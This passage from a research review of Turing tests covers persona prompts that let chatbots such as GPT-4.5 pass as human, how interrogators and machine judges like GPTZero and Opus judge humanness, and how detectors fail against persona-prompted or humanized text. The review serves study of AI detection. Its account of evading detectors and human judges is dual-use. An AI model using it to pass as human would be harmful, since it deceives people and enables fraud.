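A reason with the opposite mix of games would score 37% and look harmful. To test whether a cue works, an experimenter would have to tell randomly chosen interrogators to use it and compare their results with those of the other interrogators, with both groups facing the same machine.

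People may also decide first and invent a reason afterwards. Zhao and colleagues could check this because they had measured features of each response, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, and found which ones predicted people's choices. People's explanations matched those features fairly well, and better than GPT-5's explanations did when it acted as judge. So the reasons interrogators give are probably informative about what they relied on, even if it misled them.

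Zhao and colleagues also found that a good cue can stop working when a new model comes out. GPT-4's responses were much longer than people's, and people who treated length as a sign of a machine were usually right. The difference in length was far smaller for GPT-5. Its responses still differed from people's in punctuation and typing errors, and a simple statistical model could tell them from human ones 93% of the time, but people made only modest use of these features. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group chats between several people and several AI agents. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, and people could identify the agents, but the agents' shorter messages often resembled human ones. A persona prompt that limits most replies to a few words removes the length cue.

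### Knowing about AI

In Jones and Bergen's surveys, neither age, knowledge of language models, nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted how accurately people told the models from humans. In the fifteen-minute games, no characteristic that Jones and Bergen measured made a significant difference. Undergraduates who thought they had done well had done somewhat better, but this was not true of the online participants.

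Zhao and colleagues mostly found the same, except that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's response. People familiar with AI also did better in Li and colleagues' speech experiment. Judges in Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish experiment mistook slang for a sign of a person. Based on that experiment, Segersven and Henttonen argue that AI literacy is one of four things that determine the outcome of a Turing test. They use the term to mean an accurate understanding of what current systems can imitate, which is more specific than experience with AI.

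This distinction probably explains why the survey answers predicted so little. Daily users mostly see a chatbot's usual style, not its style under a persona prompt. If a chatbot has fooled them online, they usually never find out, so they can't correct their idea of how a machine talks. The surveys were also crude because they relied on people's descriptions of their own knowledge, and the groups were so small that the studies could have missed a modest effect.

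### More human than human

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over a real person 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time. In a three-party test, accuracy equals Φ(d′/√2), and solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 × z(27%) = √2 × (−0.61) = −0.87

with a 95% interval from about −1.1 to −0.6. The minus sign means that interrogators told the two apart but attached the labels the wrong way round. The players of "Human or Not?" had a d′ of +0.87, so the two groups were equally good at separating machines from people. If the interrogators in the split-screen games had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time.

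One reading is that GPT-4.5 failed the test, because the aim is to be indistinguishable from a person and the model was distinguishable. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) go further in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, arguing that a machine should never outperform people at seeming human, and that accuracy below 50% means the researchers ran the experiment badly. A perfect imitation would win half its games on average, but a well-run experiment can still produce accuracy below 50% if the interrogators share a mistaken idea of how people talk. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake as a judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. It associated long responses with people, and its d′ was −1.11 when it had to find the human response.

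On the other reading, GPT-4.5 succeeded, because a Turing test measures how well a witness matches what interrogators expect. Jones and Bergen prefer this reading. They answer the objection by pointing out that real people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the time because of personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. A machine therefore only has to seem more human than most people, just as it might write better poetry than most people.

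How unusual a person would have to be to match GPT-4.5 depends on how much people vary. Suppose that each human witness has a typical level of convincingness, and that these levels have a standard deviation of τ, in the same units as d′. A machine that is δ more convincing than the average person then has a win rate of

win rate = Φ(δ / √(2 + τ²))

If τ is 1, a 73% win rate means that δ is 1.06, and about one person in seven would be at least as convincing as the machine. If τ is 0.5, δ is 0.92 and only about one person in 30 would be. Each participant in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games was a witness four times, so the transcripts could be used to estimate τ, but only roughly with so few games per person.

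The reply shows that a 73% win rate is compatible with behaviour inside the human range, but not that the model is indistinguishable from people. Unlike a random sample of people, the model plays the same character in every game, so someone who learned to recognise that character could identify the machine. Success at matching expectations is enough for a fraudster, who needs to convince each victim only once. But the negative d′ is good evidence that the model does not talk as people do. Jones and Bergen expect such results to change quickly as people revise their ideas of machines.

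### Whether people can learn

If interrogators are wrong in a consistent direction, feedback ought to help, since they need only learn to interpret the same evidence in the opposite way. The clearest experiment on feedback used written texts. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a person had written one passage, and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. Randomly chosen participants learned after each pair whether they were right, while the control group learned their results only at the end.

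Accuracy was 65.1% with immediate feedback and 55.4% without it (d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19). Nobody told the participants what to look for, and many started with false assumptions, such as how rigid or readable a machine's style would be. Those without feedback made the most errors when they were most confident, as Jones and Bergen's interrogators did against GPT-4.5. Feedback largely removed this problem. Milička and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on several kinds of brief training, in which only training with examples had a significant effect.

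This may not carry over to conversation, because the Czech readers could not ask questions and GPT-4o was imitating a style, not trying to pass as a person. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) comes closer to a live test. Middle-school pupils played a group game in which they had to vote out an AI agent hidden among them, and several later told an interviewer that they had improved. One had voted out two humans in the first round but "knew what patterns to look for" in the second. These are the pupils' own accounts, and they may have learned only the habits of that one agent.

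Rahimov and colleagues tested whether a stricter set-up helps. In their simple version, people on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk chatted for two minutes with one partner, always an AI, for a fixed $0.50. In the enhanced version, interrogators had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, then chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. The interrogator and the human witness each earned another $0.50 if the interrogator was right.

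| Llama 3.2 1B | Simple version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt | 68% correct (28 of 41) | 93% correct (27 of 29) |
| Persona prompt | 44% correct (18 of 41) | 71% correct (22 of 31) |

Rahimov and colleagues conclude that the environment makes a large difference, but they changed the time, the format, the instructions and the payment together, so the effect of the bonus alone is unknown. The two columns also measure different things. Every partner in the simple version was a machine, so a group that always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. The 71% comes from a proper three-party test, but Llama 3.2 1B is a very small model, far weaker than the models that passed Jones and Bergen's tests. Paying the human witness may matter as much as paying the interrogator, because a witness with money at stake has a reason to help.

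The evidence on whether expertise helps is also mixed. PARRY's judges were experts and did no better than chance. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which teachers tried to identify machine-written student essays. Experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on good essays but failed on poor ones, apparently because they did not expect an AI to write badly on purpose. A persona prompt exploits the same assumption. But Temtsin's interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo almost every time, although the experimenters had deliberately excluded computer scientists.

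Jones and Bergen suggest that future work test feedback, bonuses and expert interrogators. It would be useful to train interrogators with feedback against one persona and then test them against a new one. An operator can rewrite a persona prompt in minutes, so training that works against only one persona would give people little protection.

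## Machines as judges

Training and expertise seem to help human judges only to a limited extent, so researchers have also tried using programs as judges. A Turing test with a machine judge is called an inverted test. Most current inverted tests check whether software can detect chatbots, but the idea began as a way to study how people come to see others as having minds.

### Watt's proposal

Stuart Watt proposed using a machine as the judge in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996). He argued that Turing's test relies on the interrogator's naive psychology, an ability people evolved to predict and understand how others behave in complex societies. In *The Naive Psychology Manifesto* he describes it as the ability to see one another "as minds rather than as bodies". In the ordinary test, a machine only has to trigger this ability in someone else, but a machine judge needs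 something like the ability itself, which lets researchers directly study how it decides who has a mind.

Watt wanted the machine to show "the same regularities and anomalies in the ascription of mental states" as a person, rather than to be as accurate as possible. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, quote his condition for passing. The machine must be unable to tell one human from another, or a human from a machine that passes the ordinary test, but able to tell a human from a machine that people can recognise. A perfect detector would therefore fail. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt for the human 73% of the time, so a judge that passed Watt's test should make the same mistake about as often.

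### Reading a transcript instead of asking questions

To compare human and machine judges fairly, both must get the same evidence, usually transcripts of earlier Turing tests. When people judge from transcripts, it is called a displaced test. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave transcripts to human readers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, while the human readers were right 48.6% of the time. Both models also did worse than the interrogators. But the readers came from a different population than the interrogators, so it was unclear whether they did worse because they could not ask questions.

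Rathi and colleagues removed this problem in 2025 by running both studies at the same time with students from one pool. The interrogators, 111 undergraduates, played 616 two-party games of up to five minutes. About 64% of the witnesses were machines. Most of these were GPT-4o with one of nine prompts, and some were ELIZA. Fifty other students each read 50 of the transcripts. GPT-4o then judged the same transcripts, one at a time, with the same instructions.

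| Judge | Real people judged human | Machines judged human | Correct verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 |
| Human readers | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 |

The readers were not significantly less accurate than the interrogators, even though they could not choose the questions or see how long a witness took to reply. Rathi and colleagues conclude that displacement matters less than the 2024 study suggested and that GPT-4o is a significantly worse judge than people.

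The last column, calculated from their figures, suggests that GPT-4o's sensitivity was about the same as the human judges'. It scored 49% because it answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts when only 36% of the witnesses were people. Its d′ of 0.73 predicts about 70% accuracy if it had seen one human and one machine at a time and picked the more human of the two, against 72% for the interrogators.

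The average combines very different results for different witnesses, however. GPT-4o recognised ELIZA as a machine 84% of the time, but it judged another copy of GPT-4o human 95% of the time, more often than it did real people. That copy wrote in an informal, misspelt style, using a prompt based on the one that had done best in Jones and Bergen's public experiment. Human readers also judged it human more often than real people, 84% of the time against 73%. Paired choices between this witness and a person would not have helped either kind of judge.

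By Watt's standard, what matters is whether GPT-4o gave the same verdicts as people. Rathi and colleagues measured this with kappa, a score that is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Readers had a kappa of 0.43 with the interrogators and 0.54 with one another. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.20 with the interrogators and 0.27 with the readers' consensus. Its tendency to answer "human" must account for part of this gap, because a judge that rarely answers "machine" can rarely agree with people when they give that answer.

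Disagreement among human readers is also a problem for Watt. Two readers of the same transcript gave different verdicts 32% of the time, so a machine has no single human opinion to match. Rathi and colleagues doubt that agreeing with any particular person's verdicts is a meaningful standard. A reasonable fix would be to require the machine to agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, which GPT-4o did not do.

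### 557 pairs of conversations

William Hager, Ishika Rathi and colleagues turned the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's split-screen experiments into a standard test for judges, *Inverse Turing Bench*. After leaving out the shortest conversations, they had 557 pairs, each made up of the two conversations from one game. For each pair, the judge has to say which witness is human.

Hager and colleagues tested two kinds of program, model judges and statistical detectors. A model judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict. In their prompt, the researchers gave the model no worked examples and told it to ignore the interrogator and look closely, since the AI was "highly advanced". A statistical detector classifies text using word probabilities or patterns learned from human and machine writing. The table gives selected results. The human figure is for the original interrogators, who had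 talked to the witnesses.

| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.1% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% |
| DetectGPT, an open-source detector | 46.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% |

Newer and larger models generally did better, with some exceptions. More reasoning before the answer hardly helped. Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% without reasoning and 77.9% with the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.2% to 58.4%. Longer conversations were not reliably easier to judge.

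Seven in ten is a good score for a judge that cannot ask questions. However, people who were trying to expose a machine wrote all the questions in the transcripts, which therefore probably contain more clues than an ordinary chat does. A model may do worse at judging a conversation between a chatbot and a person who suspects nothing.

Anyone can submit verdicts to the benchmark's public leaderboard. The published results stop at Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so they don't cover several later models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5. *Frontier models need only one text*, discussed below, tests some of these later models, though on prose.

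### Why the two kinds of judge fail in opposite places

The most useful result appears only when the pairs are split by the kind of machine witness. Almost half of the machine witnesses had the persona prompt for an introverted 19-year-old.

| Judge | Machine without the persona (286 pairs) | Machine with the persona (271 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
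| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona lowered Opus's accuracy by 37 points and the interrogators' by 29. Opus and GPT-5.5 stayed somewhat above chance against it, while the interrogators were well below. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It did poorly on ELIZA, which it picked out in only 59% of 61 pairs, a result that guessing could easily produce. Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

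A model judge reads for meaning, so it can notice that a witness dodges questions, knows too much or keeps turning the interrogator's words back into questions. This makes ELIZA easy for it to identify, but the persona prompt changes these very traits. In the sample pair that Hager and colleagues print, one witness likes hiking and orders a cheeseburger without tomato. The other plays video games, recommends a taco place and hasn't heard of a group of players that the interrogator mentions. The second is presumably the machine, because it uses "fr" and "ngl", the two examples of slang in the persona prompt, but nothing it writes would be odd from a student in San Diego.

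A statistical detector pays little attention to whether an answer makes sense. The basic method starts from the probability that a language model gives to each word after the words before it. Text that the model finds very predictable is more likely to come from a machine. DetectGPT refines this by making small changes to a passage that keep its meaning and measuring how much the probability drops:

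score = log p(original) − average of log p(changed versions)

DetectGPT scores a text by how much changes to its wording lower its probability under a language model. A language model tends to choose wording close to the most probable, so most changes to its text lower the probability and the score is high. People choose words for other reasons, so changes to their text can raise or lower the probability. The method's weakness is that the probabilities have to come from a particular model. Hager and colleagues used OPT-125M, a very small model that probably resembles GPT-4.5 too little to be useful, and short chat messages contain few words to measure. In their test, DetectGPT did no better than guessing.

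GPTZero did much better. Hager and colleagues class it with the probability methods but also describe it as trained on the patterns of popular language models. A persona prompt tells a model to be relaxed and leave out full stops, but the model still picks each word in its usual way, and GPTZero apparently detects traces of this. ELIZA's replies are originally human text, since it only reuses Weizenbaum's phrases and the interrogator's own words. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more of a language-model detector than an AI detector.

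Combining the two kinds of judge could offset the weaknesses of each. GPTZero was right in about 93% of the 496 pairs in which the machine was a language model. Using GPTZero for those pairs and Opus for the ELIZA pairs would have given an overall accuracy of 94%. In practice, nobody would know beforehand which pairs included ELIZA, but a combined system could probably tell, because ELIZA is so easy for a model judge to identify.

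GPTZero is only one detector, and detectors differ widely in accuracy. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares three commercial detectors and one open-source program on a large collection of human and machine writing. The commercial detectors did better, and one of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse. It stayed largely accurate on passages under 50 words and on text reworked by a "humanizer", a tool for disguising machine writing. The other detectors were less consistent in these cases. A persona prompt works a little like a humanizer, and chat messages are short, so Pangram might also do well on the benchmark, but Jabarian and Imas did not test conversations.

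### Judges that may have met the witnesses before

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out after all the models they judged. Developers train new models on text that includes much of older models' output, so the judges may have learned how GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o writes. Hager and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing judges on witnesses of their own generation. They also found that a small language model trained on labelled pairs from the benchmark reached 78% on pairs it had not seen, matching Opus, while a program that only counted words stayed at chance. The transcripts therefore contain patterns that a judge can learn, and a model trained on similar material would have an advantage.

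A judge model may have read the conversations, which are also public, but its advantage more likely comes from familiarity with a model's ordinary style. The persona prompt hides that style, and with it Opus's accuracy fell almost to chance. If Opus had memorised who was human, the prompt should not have mattered much.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) supports the idea that familiarity matters when judging written prose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon identified almost perfectly which of the three biggest labs a text came from, but whether they could name the exact model depended on how long it had been public. A judge may therefore be less accurate on today's chatbots than on last year's, and a benchmark with a fixed set of witnesses will overstate its accuracy on current chatbots more with each new generation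 of judges.

### Three machines caught in 98 tests

In October 2026 news outlets reported an experiment in which chatbots did far worse as judges. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, wrote that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, gave the total as 238. Both reports were based on *When machines judge humanness*, a paper by researchers at Paris Cité University.

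The judges were seven language models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.5, Mistral's Large 2.1 and DeepSeek's V3. Unlike the judges in the transcript studies, each one questioned the hidden participants itself. It asked a participant up to ten questions, then gave a verdict, a probability that the participant was human, and its reasons. The participants were 20 members of the research group and the language models themselves. The models had either a minimal prompt, which told them to hide their identity and talk like a human, or a longer one that asked for a consistent personality, short answers and occasional small mistakes.

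The two totals are consistent if every judge questioned every participant. Seven judges questioning 20 people make 140 tests, and seven judges questioning seven models with two prompts each make 98, for a total of 238. The judges therefore caught a machine in three of 98 tests, or 3%, and "three out of 238" understates their detection rate. Müller's figure of 6.1% for the minimal prompt is three out of 49. With the longer prompt, the judges caught none.

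Three per cent is far below the 78% that Opus 4.6 reached on *Inverse Turing Bench*. One difference is that the Paris judges gave a verdict on one participant, while Opus chose between two. Hager and colleagues ran GPTZero both ways on the same conversations, which gives a direct test of how much this matters. GPTZero was right 77.4% of the time when it classified each conversation separately, and 89.4% of the time when it picked the conversation with the higher probability of being human.

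Signal detection theory predicts most of that improvement. An unbiased judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2) on single verdicts and Φ(d′/√2) on paired choices. An accuracy of 77.4% on single verdicts corresponds to a d′ of 1.50, which predicts 86% on paired choices. The remaining three points could come from a slightly biased cut-off, or from both conversations in a pair having the same interrogator and often the same questions.

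So the format can cost a judge a good deal, especially one with a strong leaning. GPT-4o went from a predicted 70% on pairs to 49% on single verdicts for this reason. The Paris judges leaned towards "human" even more strongly. But the format can't explain their whole failure, because their ratings also pointed the wrong way. They gave machines an average probability of 0.88 of being human and real people only 0.78. If they had compared a person with a machine and picked the higher rating, they would usually have picked the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 0.2. The judges would then have chosen the real person in

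Φ(−0.10 / (√2 × 0.2)) = 36%

of pairs. Pairing would have removed their leaning and left them worse than guessing.

The age of the judges probably explains more. They were models from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Opus 4.1, also from 2025, scored only about 60% on the benchmark even with paired choices. They also had to recognise models of their own generation, so they could not have learned much about them in training. Their choice of questions may also have lowered their accuracy. The most common topics were emotions (14%), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%), and the most common reasons for a verdict were an authentic personality and believable emotions. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experience were among the least effective that people asked. According to Müller, when a judge did catch a machine, the main clue was the regular structure of its answers.

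The result for real people comes from only 20 participants, all colleagues, who may have answered in similar ways. But the machines' results do not depend on those participants, and 95 of the 98 machines got past the judges, which is too many to be explained by a small sample.

### What training adds

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of machine judges, with 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they report that even simple AI judges outperformed people. This seems at first to contradict the Paris result. Conversation was one of six tasks, along with captioning images, associating words, naming colours, listing objects in a picture and predicting where people look.

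Most of these AI judges are support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, rather than chatbots, according to an earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans*. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and use. The classifier then finds the boundary that best separates examples labelled human from examples labelled machine.

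In the conversation task, people chatted with each other or with one of nine mostly older models, and models also chatted among themselves. Each side usually wrote up to 12 messages. Human judges read a conversation and recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time (d′ about 0.34). The classifier saw only single sentences and recognised people 65% of the time and machines 67% of the time (d′ about 0.82). Facebook's BlenderBot was the hardest model for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier, probably because people followed the conversation while the classifier detected regularities in BlenderBot's sentences.

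The classifier had seen thousands of labelled sentences from the models it was tested on, whereas the human judges had no training. When Zhang and colleagues gave people some trials with feedback and trained a classifier on equally few examples, the two did about equally well on conversations. When they tested the classifier on a model missing from its training data, it did slightly worse than people. The classifier's advantage therefore holds for models it was trained on, and it would be at a disadvantage when judging a new chatbot.

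ChatGPT also served as an untrained judge of conversations. It performed poorly without examples. Given one labelled conversation as an example, it correctly identified people 59% of the time and machines 56% of the time. It did better than the trained classifier on conversations between a person and a machine, but was close to chance when both speakers were people or both were machines. A mixed conversation lets the judge compare a person with a machine directly, much as a pair of transcripts does.

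Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test, with a completely different result. Interrogators questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo through a phone app and told the two apart every time. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes revealed that it was an AI by giving that as its reason for refusing a question. Interrogators made some mistakes when the model was LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off.

Different transcripts may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the small gap that Rathi and colleagues found between interrogators and readers. Rathi's readers saw real interrogations, including the awkward questions, while Zhang's readers saw friendly chats about sport or films in which nobody was trying to expose anyone. Having someone ask probing questions may matter more than whether the judge is the one asking them.

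### A room where everyone judges

In most inverted tests, a machine is either a judge or a witness. Christian Di Maio and colleagues combined the two roles in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* An automatic manager put participants into chat rooms of four under the names A to D, without telling anyone how many were human. After three minutes, everyone had to name the humans in the room, and the manager assigned them to new rooms. Seventeen people and 19 agents took part. The agents ran on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and each agent's prompt gave it a personality.

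People were right 72% of the time and the agents 47%. It is hard to say how good 72% is, because it is unclear what was counted. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. But they report that half of the participants whom people marked as human were human, and that people found 66% of the humans. If the 72% counts verdicts on individual participants, these figures imply that about 28% of the participants were human, so someone who marked everybody as a machine would also have scored 72%. On this reading, people could still tell humans from machines, since they marked about 66% of the humans and 25% of the machines as human (a d′ of about 1.1), but the accuracy figure does not show it.

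The agents marked too many participants as human, as GPT-4o and the Paris judges did. They did this despite two strong clues in the text: the agents wrote about three and a half times as many messages as people did, and people made twice as many spelling mistakes. A trained classifier would have found both patterns quickly. The agents were small models with no examples to learn from, so their failure is weak evidence about the best models. But the leaning towards "human" has appeared in three separate experiments, and the AI judges of recorded speech in Li and colleagues' study were right only 45% of the time on average.

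One explanation is that developers have trained chatbots to be polite and trusting, so they accept what a participant claims about itself. Another is that the word "human" fits fluent and friendly text, which makes up most of what a chatbot reads. Experimenters can correct for the bias without knowing its cause. They can ask the judge for a probability and set the cut-off using conversations in which they already know who is human, or they can have the judge choose between two conversations.

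### Who is human, and who seems human

A model judge can estimate who is human or predict who people would think is human. The same judge is unlikely to be good at both, because people are often wrong in a consistent direction.

For a website that wants to remove automated accounts, *Inverse Turing Bench* suggests that a good statistical detector is the best choice against known language models, with a model judge alongside it for other kinds of programs. But a moderator usually judges one account at a time, not a matched pair, so GPTZero's 77% is the more realistic figure. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots and the detector is equally likely to misjudge a bot or a person, it would flag 77 bots and about 204 people, so nearly three in four flagged accounts would belong to people. Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding how many false accusations to tolerate and then comparing detectors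 at that limit. In their study, only Pangram kept false accusations to 0.5% and still caught machine text reliably.

A company that wants to know whether customers will take its chatbot for a person needs human opinions, and GPTZero would mislead it badly. In the benchmark's 557 pairs, GPTZero was right 498 times and the interrogators 304 times, so they must have disagreed on at least 194 pairs, or 35%. Opus 4.6 must have disagreed with the interrogators on at least 23%. The real figures are probably higher. For comparison, a reader in the 2025 study disagreed with the original interrogator 32% of the time.

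A machine judge can be as accurate as people without reaching the same verdicts. Hager and colleagues summarise Watt's test as passed when a machine judges on a par with people. GPT-5.4-mini comes very close, with 55.1% accuracy against the interrogators' 54.6%. But if its mistakes fell in different games from theirs, it could have disagreed with them in up to 90% of the pairs. Watt's own wording includes regularities and anomalies, so to pass his test a judge would have to be wrong about the same witnesses as people are.

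Even predicting human verdicts would not show that a machine has naive psychology. Interrogators rely heavily on style, such as slang and typing errors, and when GPT-4o judged a witness human, it cited an informal tone even more often than people did. A program that counted slang words could probably predict many human verdicts without any idea of what a mind is. Hager and colleagues point out that accuracy does not show naive psychology either, since GPTZero has no model of minds and was more accurate than every language model in the test. Watt's argument may still work for the harder verdicts, which people explain by what a witness would want or know, but an experimenter would have to collect those separately.

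A machine judge trained to predict human verdicts also goes out of date. One trained on verdicts from 2025 will keep mistaking a chatbot that poses as a terse 19-year-old for a human after real interrogators have learned not to. If a developer trains a chatbot on that judge's ratings, the chatbot will learn to convince the interrogators of 2025 rather than current ones, unless someone keeps collecting new human verdicts to update the judge.

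## Scoring human-likeness without an interrogation

A live Turing test needs a new round of human participants for every chatbot, which is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a program in a week. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to score a program's replies. Most use ratings by people or verdicts by another program, and none lets an interrogator question a hidden witness. They also measure different things under the name of human-likeness, so the same chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

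### Learned judges and learned opponents

For years, researchers scored a chatbot's reply by how many words it shared with a real person's reply. They most often used BLEU, a score developed for machine translation. It works badly for conversation because most remarks allow many good answers. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. The real reply was about a film on Turing, and a program answered "Nah, let's do something active." That answer is reasonable, but BLEU would rate it very low because it shares no words with the real one.

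Lowe and colleagues built a program called ADEM that learns to predict human ratings instead. Crowdworkers rated 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. ADEM turns the conversation so far (c), the real reply (r) and the reply under test (r̂) into lists of numbers that represent their content, and calculates

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

The score is high when the new reply resembles the conversation and the real reply. Training adjusts M and N to bring the scores close to the human ratings, and the constants α and β put the result roughly on the 1-to-5 scale. On new replies, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the ratings, while BLEU's best correlation was 0.12. Even reply length was more closely correlated with the ratings (0.27) than BLEU was. People tended to rate short replies higher, probably because a short, generic reply fits almost anything,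 and Lowe and colleagues had to rebalance the training examples so that ADEM would not simply give short replies higher scores.

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) then showed in *Re-evaluating ADEM* that ADEM was easy to fool. They started from real replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average.

| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The real reply | 2.75 |
| The real reply with its word order reversed | 2.75 |
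| The conversation so far, repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?", whatever the conversation | 3.18 |

ADEM gave almost every reply a score near 2.75. Sai and colleagues blame its formula, which multiplies the vectors representing the text and so tends to bunch the vectors for all replies close together. ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with human ratings on ordinary replies, but that did not make them reliable for replies unlike those in the training data.

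In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), Li, Monroe and colleagues borrowed more directly from Turing's game by training two programs against each other. A generator wrote replies, and a discriminator learned to tell them from people's replies. The generator's reward for each reply was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person had written it, an early use of human-likeness as a training target. At first the training broke down after a few hours. Whenever the generator happened to get worse, the discriminator recognised all its replies, so every reply earned a low reward and the generator got no information about what a good reply would look like. Li, Monroe and colleagues fixed this by also training the generator directly on real replies.

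The discriminator also had to be tested, because fooling an unreliable one is not evidence that the replies are human-like. The test used comparisons for which the correct score is known. For example, a reliable discriminator should score 50% when both sets of replies come from people, and 100% when it compares real replies with random ones. Sai and colleagues report that the discriminator missed these targets by 19 percentage points on average, and that the generator fooled it 9.8% of the time. A perfect imitation would have fooled it about half the time.

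### Variety as well as quality

A judge who looks at one reply at a time cannot notice that a program always gives the same kind of reply. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduces a score called HUSE to catch this. HUSE is twice the estimated error rate of the best possible judge at telling machine from human. A score of 0 means that the judge can always tell them apart, and 1 means that the two sources are identical. The ideal score is 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance between the two sources.

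Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best possible judge needs only two numbers to decide whether a sentence came from a machine or a person, its probability under the machine and its probability among people. If the machine is the likelier source, the judge answers "machine". The researchers can read the machine's probability directly from the model. To estimate the probability among people, they asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how "typical" the sentence was and averaged the ratings. On Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence really occurred.

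They collected both numbers for 100 human and 100 machine sentences, and guessed the source of each sentence from the 16 sentences closest to it. HUSE is twice the share of wrong guesses. Repeating the calculation with the human ratings alone gives a quality score, and the difference gives a diversity score:

diversity = 1 + HUSE − quality

The next table shows the results for a program that replied to Reddit comments. Its last two columns convert the scores into a judge's accuracy.

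| Temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE | Accuracy from ratings alone | Accuracy from both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 72% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 54% | 75.5% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its more likely words more often. At a temperature of 0.7, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes 2.7 times as likely. The replies improved so much that people rated them almost the same as real ones. But real people wrote many things that the model now almost never wrote, so a judge who knew what the model tended to write could tell the two apart slightly better than before.

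Ordinary Turing tests have this blind spot too, because an interrogator usually meets each persona only once.

HUSE can detect a bad imitation of human writing, but a good score doesn't prove that a model writes like a human, because a judge with better information might still find a difference. It also needs the model's word probabilities, which companies often do not reveal, and 4,000 crowdworker ratings for each set of 200 sentences. Hashimoto and colleagues applied it only to single sentences, so it misses anything that depends on how a conversation develops.

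### Sense, specificity and survival

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena and a simpler measure of human-likeness. Crowdworkers judged whether each of the chatbot's replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. In reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is both. The score, called the sensibleness and specificity average, is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

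The second question, whether a reply is specific, was needed because short, vague replies have long had an advantage in such tests. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers found 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. None of the program's replies were specific, so its average across the two questions was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%. People averaged 86% and the full version of Meena 79%. People's replies were sensible 97% of the time, which implies that only about 75% were specific.

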